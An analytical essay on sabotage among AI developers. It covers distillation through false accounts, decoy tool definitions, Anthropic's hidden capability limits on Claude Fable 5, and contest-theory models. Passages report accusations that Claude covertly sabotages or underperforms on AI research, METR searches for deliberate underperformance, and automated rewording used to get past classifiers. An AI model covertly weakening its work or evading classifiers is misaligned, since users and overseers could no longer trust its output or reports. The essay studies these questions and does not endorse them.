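# Should competing AI developers refrain from sabotaging one another when no law can make them?

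## What counts as sabotage between AI developers, and where does the law stop?

The companies and states that build advanced AI compete for customers, staff, chips and prestige, and some of the ways they can compete harm a rival directly instead of just outperforming it. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic made the accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gives only the company's own account and does not include a lawsuit among the countermeasures it lists.

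Sabotage means deliberately making a rival's project fail, slow down or go wrong, as opposed to outperforming it. The alleged copying was not sabotage, since Claude worked as well afterwards as before. It comes closer to treachery, which means harming someone by abusing trust that one has invited, if Anthropic is right that the laboratories posed as ordinary customers. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. A single act can fall into all three categories, which don't cover every harmful act. Here, "developer" means a company and "state" means a government.

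### From better products to physical attack

Most of the harm that AI developers do to one another is ordinary competition. A developer with a better model takes customers from its rivals, who have no grounds for complaint. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing openly for talent, public favour and sales. When the Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic in February 2026, after the company had opposed certain military uses of AI, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. That was opportunistic, but nothing in Murgia's account suggests that OpenAI lied to Anthropic, broke a promise to it or threatened it.

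Hiring a rival's staff can hurt it more than taking a sale, because engineers bring their know-how with them. The hiring is innocent as long as the new employer does not go after the old employer's secrets, but that limit is hard to police. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. According to Brittain's *Elon Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*, xAI claimed that OpenAI hired xAI employees to get source code and methods for launching data centres. OpenAI denied the claim. A federal court dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, when Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had presented "routine" parts of hiring as an effort to induce theft. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks $1 Million From Musk's xAI Over Dismissed Trade Secret Lawsuit* reports that xAI intends to appeal.

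A developer can also decline to sell to a rival. Anthropic, for example, openly offers no commercial access to Claude in China. Such a refusal deceives nobody, and it breaks no promise unless a contract is already in force. A supplier that cuts off a rival to stall its project still meets the definition of sabotage, so calling an act sabotage does not settle whether it is wrong. Pressing third parties to refuse as well looks different. In counterclaims filed in November 2026, OpenAI alleged that Apple had pressed suppliers not to work with it. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* reports OpenAI's claim in the filing that one supplier moved its work to the night shift. WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026) reports that another withdrew from planned work after alleged threats. Apple calls the counterclaims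 a distraction from its own suit. The dispute is about consumer devices, but the same pressure could work on a supplier of chips or computing power.

Copying by deceit usually means distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation wrongs a rival when the copier obtains the outputs under a false name and against terms it has accepted. In silent degradation, the seller deliberately gives a customer worse output without telling them. Anthropic did this for some AI-development requests to Claude Fable 5 before deciding to make the limits visible (Fortune, 2026). This harm is peculiar because the victim pays for the bad output and may go on to build on it.

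Stealing secrets means taking what a rival never offered for sale, such as source code or a model's trained weights. In its suit against OpenAI, for example, Apple alleges that OpenAI employees used a stolen Apple laptop and exploited an authentication bug to enter a shared network, according to Larson. The claims are unproven, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Theft mainly speeds up the thief and leaves the victim's project running, so like distillation it falls outside the strict definition of sabotage, however serious it is.

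Most people think of sabotage as corrupting a rival's data or code. An intruder alters training data or plants a fault in the software so that the model trains badly, and must hide the change because a developer that finds it will undo it. A physical attack on a data centre needs no concealment. Writers on AI discuss such attacks mainly as something states might do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), for example, describes a scenario, similar to the proposed deterrence regime MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects.

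| Act | Deception | Broken promise | Damage to the rival's work or property | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a better product | No | No | No | No |
| Hiring its staff | No | No, unless the hire hands over secrets | No | No |
| Refusing to sell to it | No | Only if a contract is running | No, though work may stall | Only if used as leverage |
| Copying it by deceit | Yes | Yes, of the terms of service | No | No |
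| Secretly worse service | Yes | Depends on the terms | Yes | No |
| Stealing secrets | Usually | Yes, if an insider helps | Secrecy lost, work intact | No |
| Corrupting data or code | Yes | Yes, if an insider or supplier does it | Yes | No |
| Physical attack | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Often, beforehand |

The order of the rows is approximate. Secretly degrading a handful of answers is less serious than stealing a whole model, so a reasonable person could swap those two.

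### Ruses and perfidy

Half of these acts normally rely on deception, and some deceptions are much worse than others. Lawyers who deal with war have had to sort them, because armies constantly deceive one another and nobody expects them to stop. A ruse of war misleads an enemy who knows he may be misled. Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation are all lawful ruses. Perfidy abuses a protection that the law provides. Examples from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) include pretending to surrender, pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce and misusing the red cross emblem.

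The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* sets out four conditions that a cyber operation must all meet to count as perfidy under customary law. The operation must relate to a protection that the law of armed conflict specifically grants. It must invite the adversary to believe that he is entitled to that protection or must grant it. The attacker must intend to betray that belief, and someone must be killed or injured as a result (the ICRC would add capture, but the United States would not). Perfidy is treated more harshly than tricks such as camouflage mainly because of the damage it does to trust, rather than the size of the lie. If a soldier raises a white flag and then fires, the enemy has less reason to trust the signal, which makes it harder for others to surrender safely.

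A similar distinction applies to deceptions among AI developers. In leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a programmer writing as alex000kim (2026) found a setting that adds fake tool definitions to the system's instructions, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model collects polluted data. This is almost a decoy in the military sense, at least while it misleads only copiers. Opening accounts under false names looks more like feigning civilian status, because sellers can't do business without generally trusting their customers. Silently degrading a product is harder to classify. The seller has invited customers to rely on the product, which suggests perfidy, but it may argue that a customer secretly building a competitor in breach of the terms had no right to rely on it.

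The comparison is limited because developers are not at war, and a company that buys software has not accepted being a target, as a soldier has. The legal ban on perfidy is also much narrower than the moral idea. The Cyber Law Toolkit notes that the ban does not cover operations that only damage property or have effects only in cyberspace. A state could wreck a data centre by a treacherous trick without committing perfidy if nobody was hurt, although it might well break other rules. But we can still ask of each deception in AI whether the deceiver itself invited the trust it exploited.

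### Which law applies, and three gaps in it

When both companies are in the same country, existing law covers most of the more serious acts. Statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain make it a crime to break into a computer or damage its data without authority. Trade-secret statutes let a company sue a rival that obtains its secrets by theft, bribery, misrepresentation or inducing an employee to break a duty of confidence. The American statute permits reverse engineering, so it is debatable whether using false accounts to distill a rival's model counts as stealing a secret or studying a product on sale. Refusing to sell to a rival is generally lawful, subject to antitrust law.

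Contracts prohibit some conduct that computer-crime law does not. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, as the company states in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a computer system does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A rival that buys access honestly and then misuses it therefore mainly risks a claim for breach of contract.

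The rules between states are weaker. No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, though nearly every state punishes the foreign spies it catches. Customary international law forbids a state from using coercion to intervene in matters that another state may decide for itself, and the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force. A missile aimed at a data centre would plainly fall under the Charter's ban, but lawyers can dispute whether either rule covers a cyber operation that makes a private company's training run go slightly wrong.

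The law may fail to stop developers from harming one another because no rule forbids the harm. Silent degradation, in which a developer secretly worsens the service it sells to a rival, is close to such a case. The seller runs the model on its own machines, so it doesn't break into anyone's systems, and it writes the terms of service, so it can reserve a right to limit what it provides. General rules against deceptive trade practices may still apply, but nobody wrote them for this case. It is also unclear whether any rule forbids planting false material on the open web in the hope that a rival will collect it as training data, because the rival fetches the material itself.

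In other cases the rule is clear, but no authority can make the offender obey it. An American court can hear a claim against a Chinese laboratory, but the laboratory's staff and most of its property are in China, where an American judgment has little practical force. The responses Anthropic describes all rely on self-help or cooperation: detecting suspicious patterns, sharing intelligence with other laboratories and the authorities, tightening access, and making outputs less useful to copiers. A company that thought a lawsuit was hopeless would probably act this way, but that does not prove Anthropic thought so.

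The law also has little effect on breaches that nobody can detect or prove. Anthropic reports that a single prompt from a copying campaign may look harmless, and that the pattern appears only across tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts. One reseller network had mixed these with unrelated customers' requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that AI researchers and engineers use Claude Code so widely that it is hard to trace any given use to a particular competitor, so the terms bind mainly those who care about complying. Silent degradation is even harder for its victims to detect or prove, because a poor answer from a throttled model looks like a poor answer from a weak one. The xAI case shows why this difficulty shouldn't be overstated. A claim can fail for lack of evidence because the thief left no trace or because there was no thief, and a dismissal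 is no reason to assume the first.

The gaps in the law need different remedies. A legislature can write a missing rule, but it cannot give its courts power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and neither a statute nor a treaty does much for a victim who does not know it has been sabotaged.

### Anarchy and two games

Political theorists use the word anarchy, or the older phrase state of nature, for a condition in which parties have no common authority able to judge and enforce rules between them. Anarchy need not be chaotic; states trade and keep most of their treaties under it. But it makes promises hard to secure when someone would gain by breaking them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the standard case, in which all states would gain from mutual restraint, but each has an incentive to arm whatever the others do, and anarchy prevents enforceable agreements. Two American developers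 are not in anarchy, since both are subject to the courts, but their position is much the same for an act that could never be proved in court.

How to behave under anarchy depends on what each side wants, as two simple games illustrate. In the tables below, two developers each choose between restraint and sabotage. The numbers rank each developer's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result first.

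**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners offered a lighter sentence for confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the story to the mathematician Albert Tucker. If B holds back, A does better by sabotaging (4 rather than 3). If B sabotages, A still does better by sabotaging (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both sabotage and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. More trust would not help, because a player who is certain the other will hold back still does better by sabotaging.

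**Trust dilemma**

| | B restrains | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A sabotages** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the top two ranks have changed places, so each developer now prefers mutual restraint to getting away with sabotage. Each developer now does best by matching the other, so either mutual restraint or mutual sabotage can last once it is in place. The obstacle to mutual restraint is the assurance problem. Each developer would keep the rule if it were sure the other would, but neither can be sure.

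If we treat the numbers as amounts, we can calculate how confident A must be that B will show restraint. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and sabotage 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better bet once *p* passes one half. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would drop to one in eight. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) relies on this property to argue that checks on a treaty between the United States and China against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be well short of perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, sabotage is worth one point more than restraint at every value of *p*.

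Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model describes competition between AI developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a description of AI companies' competition over safety as a collective action problem, in which each company believes it benefits from defecting although all would gain by cooperating. *The Manhattan Trap* holds that states face a trust dilemma, because a war or an uncontrolled system would ruin the winner too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that must each race or pause, and the game they face depends on the model's parameters. Both states are pushed to race when they see little harm in losing control and are nearly tied in capability, while greater perceived harm can turn the contest into a trust dilemma. A bigger prize for the winner raises the level of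 perceived harm at which pausing becomes rational.

Both of those papers are about states deciding whether to build superintelligence, and their payoffs do not automatically apply to a company deciding whether to corrupt a competitor's training run. The company could gain a few months' lead or a large contract, but if caught it may face prosecution, retaliation and the loss of its customers.

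## What have AI developers done to rivals through the services they sell?

Most leading AI developers sell access to their models to almost anyone who pays, so rivals are often one another's customers. This lets a developer exploit a rival or hold it back without breaking into its systems. The buyer can use the service to copy the seller's model, and the seller can give the buyer something worse than it paid for. Anthropic has been on both sides. It accused the three Chinese laboratories of such copying, and in June 2026 it sold a quietly weakened Claude.

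### Copying Claude through false accounts

In distillation, a company sends a rival's model prompts in a field where that model is strong, records the answers and trains its own model on them, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers. This costs far less than developing the skill from scratch, because the rival has already paid for the research.

In its account of 23 February 2026, Anthropic also described more elaborate requests. Some prompts had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave the copier the steps to train on as well as the conclusion. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric. The copier could then use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from the scores it gets.

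| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought | Why Anthropic blamed this laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that fitted its product plans |

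MiniMax accounts for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce through legitimate use. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the accounts in that campaign moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

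These details are specific, and making them up would be a large risk for a company, but they all come from Anthropic, the accuser. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records or name the industry partners that it says saw the same activity, and it used the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. The news report *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes no reply from any of the three laboratories.

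Lichtenberg found many people who thought Anthropic had no right to complain. Authors had accused the company of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its own models, and in September 2025 it settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It also faced a case over scraping Reddit.

The charge of hypocrisy weakens Anthropic's objection to the copying more than its objection to the false accounts. If the laboratories lied about who they were to a seller that had barred them, Anthropic's treatment of authors does not excuse the lie. But Anthropic had just paid to settle a very similar complaint, which weakens its broader argument that nobody should turn another's work into training data without consent.

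Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because copiers had most often posed as these, which burdens customers who copied nothing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic claims that its newer techniques against copying cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. One feature stops copiers from editing Claude's earlier words in a conversation to draw out its reasoning.

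### Decoys for copiers

The fake tool definitions that alex000kim found in Claude Code's leaked source would make a model copied from Claude worse rather than prevent the copying. A coding assistant calls tools, which are small programs that do things like read a file or run a command, and its instructions describe the tools available. If a developer trained a model on sessions containing the fake definitions, the model might try to call tools that don't exist. Ordinary customers should be unaffected as long as Claude ignores the fake tools and uses the real ones.

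The leaked source code shows that Anthropic built the decoy mechanism, but not how widely the company used it, whether any rival trained on the decoys, or whether doing so made the rival's model worse. The decoys could also mislead people with a good reason to record their own sessions, such as researchers who study how coding assistants behave.

Even so, decoys are a mild measure. Unlike what Anthropic did in June, they do damage that a copier can avoid completely by not copying, and they give honest customers no new reason to doubt Claude's answers.

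### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic at first kept its Mythos-class models from the public because they were so good at finding flaws in software. On 9 June 2026 it released one of them, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers (programs that screen each request) to catch dangerous uses. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

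The launch announcement listed only those categories, but Section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, added another. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development" (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude). The examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Unlike the other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces the original.

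The passage listed several ways to do this. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model processed it, add numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction (steering vectors), or retrain a small part of the model or a small add-on to it (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). In each case, the customer would still get an answer from Fable 5, but a worse one. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

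The safety reason was that recent Claude models could by then speed up the development of models like themselves. Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", as it had written in a risk report that February. The passage also had a commercial side, since a technical limit would enforce the ban on building competing models even against customers who ignored the terms of service. Without such a limit, Anthropic could cut off only the rivals it recognised, as it had done with OpenAI in August 2025, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

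Neither reason explains why the safeguard was silent, since Anthropic could have passed these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did with requests about biology. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers a plausible explanation, though it is the writer's and not Anthropic's. People trying to get around a classifier often use software that tries thousands of wordings and learns from each failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker who gets a notice knows at once that the attempt has failed, but can learn very little from a slightly worse answer.

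The same writer asked why, if silence is so effective, Anthropic didn't use it against hackers, who seem more dangerous than people designing training pipelines. One reader of the post thought Chinese laboratories would learn to spot the weakened answers within a few hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never used the full-strength model for AI research could tell the difference.

### Why customers objected

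The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. The critics included open-model researchers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed approach, safety experts who usually sided with it, and a former employee (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The developer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). He believed Anthropic had never announced such a measure before.

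Much of the anger came from people who were not building a rival to Claude. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" is vague, and a lot of safety research sits close to it, including work on how models represent information internally and how to train them to behave safely. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that when its writer asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the limits, almost none could tell, and that they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result.

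Anthropic's figure of 0.03% is small, but it could include many wrongly flagged requests. The limits would affect about 300 requests in a million. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary request in 10,000, about 100 of those 300, or a third, would be mistakes. The real error rate may have been better or worse, but even a very accurate filter can be wrong about a large share of what it flags when its target is rare. The mistakes would also mainly affect people doing technical work on AI, since their requests look most like the ones the classifier is meant to catch.

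When a filter is visible, the people it wrongly affects complain, and the company corrects it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits such complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. Under the hidden limits, nobody would have known there was anything to complain about, and Anthropic could have widened the filter later without outsiders noticing more than a vague decline in quality.

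Other critics doubted Anthropic's motive. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. These criticisms don't refute the safety argument, which was about developers with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. But Anthropic decided whose safeguards were too weak, and it stood to gain commercially from that decision.

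In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its product to build frontier models, even if its motive was partly or wholly competitive, and that its serious mistake was hiding what it was doing. He seems right that most of the wrong lay in the secrecy, since companies don't generally owe their competitors help.

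It is less obvious that the hidden limits amounted to sabotage. Anthropic had no duty to release Fable 5, but the limits could do more than withhold help. They could leave a customer worse off than if the model had never been released. A customer who gets a mediocre answer about training infrastructure and thinks it is the model's best work may spend weeks and a large computing budget on an inferior design, whereas a refusal would have sent him elsewhere. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding its rivals up, but the method could slow them down, and a company that knew this and used it anyway would be committing sabotage. Nothing in the passage suggests that Anthropic meant to plant errors.

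### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, a day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The revised system card, with changes dated 11 June, describes a safeguard that passes flagged requests to an Opus model instead of weakening Fable 5's answers. Anthropic also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the old limits. Customers who asked for help with frontier development were still restricted to a weaker model, but they now knew about it.

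The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Openness may be partly responsible, because a company that shows attackers where the boundary is has a reason to draw it more widely. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. His case gives the critics a little support, because the filter caught innocent work and the answers were good enough that he would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

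Even a visible switch was easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Those who used the API, which lets programs send requests to the model, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Some testers counted refusals and fallbacks as part of the product's performance, and others tried to measure Fable 5 alone.

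*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the evaluation organisation METR, gives a rough idea of how much a customer stood to lose. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result. A flagged customer would probably lose less than this, because the fallback model was the newer Opus 4.8. The result also shows that Fable 5 remained useful for at least some work on training models.

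### Fable 5.2 and the accusations of November

Anthropic took a different approach two major releases later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) presents the two as the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security reports that during training Anthropic limited the model's gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic said the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 in these skills, and that related skills, such as coding on long tasks, had not suffered.

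According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic also said that it had exempted traditional machine-learning research and research into how models work internally, and that a separate mechanism sends a narrow class of requests to Opus 5 and tells the user. The limit imposed in training therefore applies to every customer, whereas the June limits applied only to requests a classifier had flagged.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspected another motive. He noted that METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra obligations once its models double the pace of its research, and he thought it plausible that the company had weakened the model partly to stay below that threshold. He had no direct evidence, and the day after the release Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that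 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But he also reported METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, using an internal model that customers did not have. Howard's complaint from June, that the company restrained everyone but itself, applies to this release too.

The accusation of hidden sabotage returned two weeks later, on 24 November, when the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". He also released an add-on that sends such work to other companies' models. Two days later a user called Astropulse claimed to have replicated the effect, in a post that 1.2 million people viewed. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude to sabotage work. Kowalski also cites Anthropic's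 system card, in which Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A model that gives up so often would be exasperating to work with, but giving up is different from hidden sabotage, in which a model pretends to try.

Astropulse compared training curves, the graphs of a model's progress during training, from work done by Claude with curves from work done by Google's Gemini. A gap between two companies' models is weak evidence of sabotage because the models may differ for ordinary reasons. Anthropic had also publicly limited some of the skills involved, so Claude might well do worse at such work without any deception.

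A better test keeps the model and the task the same and changes only the stated purpose. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) did this with two tasks, writing fast programs for graphics chips and fixing a bug planted in the training code of a small language model. Some runs gave Claude Code only the task. Others added that its code would become training data for a new model, and a third group added both this and that no human would check the output. In the first experiment on the chip programs, the added descriptions raised costs by 42% to 62% and lowered quality by 25%. In a larger repeat, the fall in quality was smaller and statistically inconclusive. On the repair task, Claude Code took 19% more turns but found the same fix every time. The study does not establish why Claude Code took extra steps, but with no clear loss of quality, it may have been checking its work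 more carefully.

Hetzscholdt's article, which calls for some caution because it carries a byline for ChatGPT-6, reports that METR found frequent refusals on a handful of AI research tasks, some from the model itself rather than an outside filter. METR also searched transcripts of the model's work for deliberate underperformance and found no meaningful cases, but it acknowledged that its methods could miss sophisticated behaviour or a decision the model never put into words. This result is evidence against the idea that Claude routinely and crudely sabotages research. It is weaker evidence against subtle weakening of the kind Anthropic described in June, because a steering vector can change an answer without leaving any statement of intent in the transcript.

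### Refusal, disclosed weakening and silent degradation

A seller that does not want to help a rival can refuse openly, supply something weaker and disclose it, or supply something weaker in secret. All three can deny the rival the same capability, but only the third hides from the rival that it is getting a weaker product.

| | Open refusal | Disclosed weakening | Silent degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
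| **What the user knows** | The seller won't help with this request | The help is weaker, for this request or for a whole field | At most, that some answers are deliberately worse |
| **What the user can do** | Rephrase, complain or go to another supplier | Accept the weaker help or use another model for that work | Compare with other models, or distrust every answer |
| **Who else is harmed** | Innocent users whom the filter catches | Everyone who needs the limited skill, including safety researchers | Innocent users who can't find out, and anyone who relies on their work |

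Keeping a restriction secret helps the seller by giving attackers less to learn from. But limiting what the model learns in training offers similar protection without deceiving anyone, because users can't easily bring out a skill the model never acquired by rewording a request, as they can to get past a filter. The drawback is that such a limit affects academics as well as competitors. That may be acceptable if the danger is serious enough to justify holding back the research, but the seller can't then claim that its restriction affects only people who break the rules.

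Anthropic published the policy behind the June limits but hid each use of it. That matters for Kant's publicity test, which condemns plans that can succeed only in secret. Customers who had read the system card knew that some answers might be deliberately worse but could not tell which. The hidden limits lasted less than two days, but they may be one reason so many people were ready to believe the accusations in November. METR could read transcripts and report that it had found no sabotage, but customers who had once paid for secretly weakened answers had some reason to want further assurance.

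## When would sabotage pay in a single contest?

As Anthropic found with its hidden limits, holding a rival back has drawbacks as well as benefits. A developer with no scruples would simply compare the two. Economists have studied that comparison for decades, mostly in offices, lobbying and sport. They call a competition a contest if the competitors try to win a prize by spending money or effort that they can't get back. Two laboratories bidding for one large government contract fit that description. The comparison is simplest if they will never compete again, because neither has to fear retaliation later.

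### Why a prize can reward harm

At a firm that promotes whoever sells the most, staff can get ahead by selling more or by making their colleagues sell less. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used this to explain why firms might pay people more equally than their performance would suggest. When pay depends on comparison with others, narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers reduces uncooperative behaviour, but it also gives people less reason to work.

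*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews the research that followed. It uses the word sabotage broadly, to include attack advertising and withholding information from a colleague. One of its examples dates from the 1890s, when the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders, without having to sell anything themselves.

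In the standard theory, a contestant adds sabotage until the loss from one more unit equals the gain. The gain is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the prize gap, which is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. The loss includes what the contestant spends on carrying out and hiding the act, plus the expected punishment.

### A contest between two equal developers

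Suppose two equally able developers compete, and winning is worth *V* more than losing. Each starts with an output of 1, and its chance of winning is its share of their total output, so each starts with a chance of one half. A can buy *a* units of sabotage at a cost of *c* each, dividing B's output by 1 + *a*. B can do the same to A with *b* units. A's chance of winning is then (1 + *a*) / (2 + *a* + *b*), and its expected payoff is *V* times that chance, minus *ca*.

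If neither has sabotaged the other, a small amount of sabotage raises A's chance of winning at a rate of one quarter per unit, so it is worthwhile whenever *c* is below *V*/4. B faces the same incentive. In equilibrium both choose the same amount, *s*, at which the expected gain from one more unit, *V* / (4(1 + *s*)), equals *c*. Therefore *s* = *V*/(4*c*) − 1.

With *V* = 100 and *c* = 5, each developer buys four units of sabotage and spends 20. Each cuts the other's output to a fifth but still has a one-half chance of winning. Their expected payoffs fall from 50 to 30, and customers get much worse products.

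The table shows the payoffs, with A's first, if each developer must choose between no sabotage and four units.

| | B restrains | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 50, 50 | 17, 63 |
| **A sabotages** | 63, 17 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains about 13 by sabotaging whatever the other does. (Players who asked what they would want everyone to do, as in the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, would choose restraint.)

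A smaller prize gap makes sabotage less attractive. If the loser received 60 instead of nothing, the gap would be 40, and each developer would choose one unit of sabotage instead of four. Punishment raises the cost of each unit of sabotage, *c*. A one-in-ten chance of losing 200 for each unit would raise *c* from 5 to 25, and neither developer would sabotage the other. If the chance of being caught fell to one in a hundred, *c* would be only 7 and each would choose about 2.6 units. A severe penalty does little to deter sabotage that is very hard to detect, such as silent degradation.

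The model leaves out how the prospect of sabotage affects the developers' own work. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, people who expect sabotage work less, and the most talented may stay out of the contest. Early leaders may also hold back to avoid becoming targets. In an innovation race, the public also loses whatever the victim would have invented.

### More rivals, and better ones

Sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of competitors grows. A developer that improves its own model gains on every rival, but a developer that damages a single rival gains only on that rival. The other competitors also benefit, without doing anything themselves. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded from this benefit to bystanders that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon.

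With *n* equal developers in the model, harming one rival is worthwhile only if *c* is below *V*/*n*². For a prize gap of 100, the threshold falls from 25 with two developers to 4 with five. With five developers, small amounts of sabotage lower the victim's chance of winning by 16 percentage points per unit, and the saboteur and the three bystanders each gain four of those points. If *c* is 5, sabotage would be worthwhile with four developers but not with five.

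This protection is much weaker when one act harms every rival at once. If the saboteur could damage all four rivals with the effort needed to damage one, the threshold would be 16 instead of 4. Planting false material on the open web could work like this, because any developer might collect it. Secretly degrading a model that many competitors use could also work this way.

In the model, a developer's best target is its strongest rival, because the first unit of sabotage is worth *V* times the saboteur's share of total output times the target's share. In a two-developer contest, the incentive to sabotage is greatest when the developers are level. If one has 90% of the output, the threshold falls from 25% of *V* to 9%.

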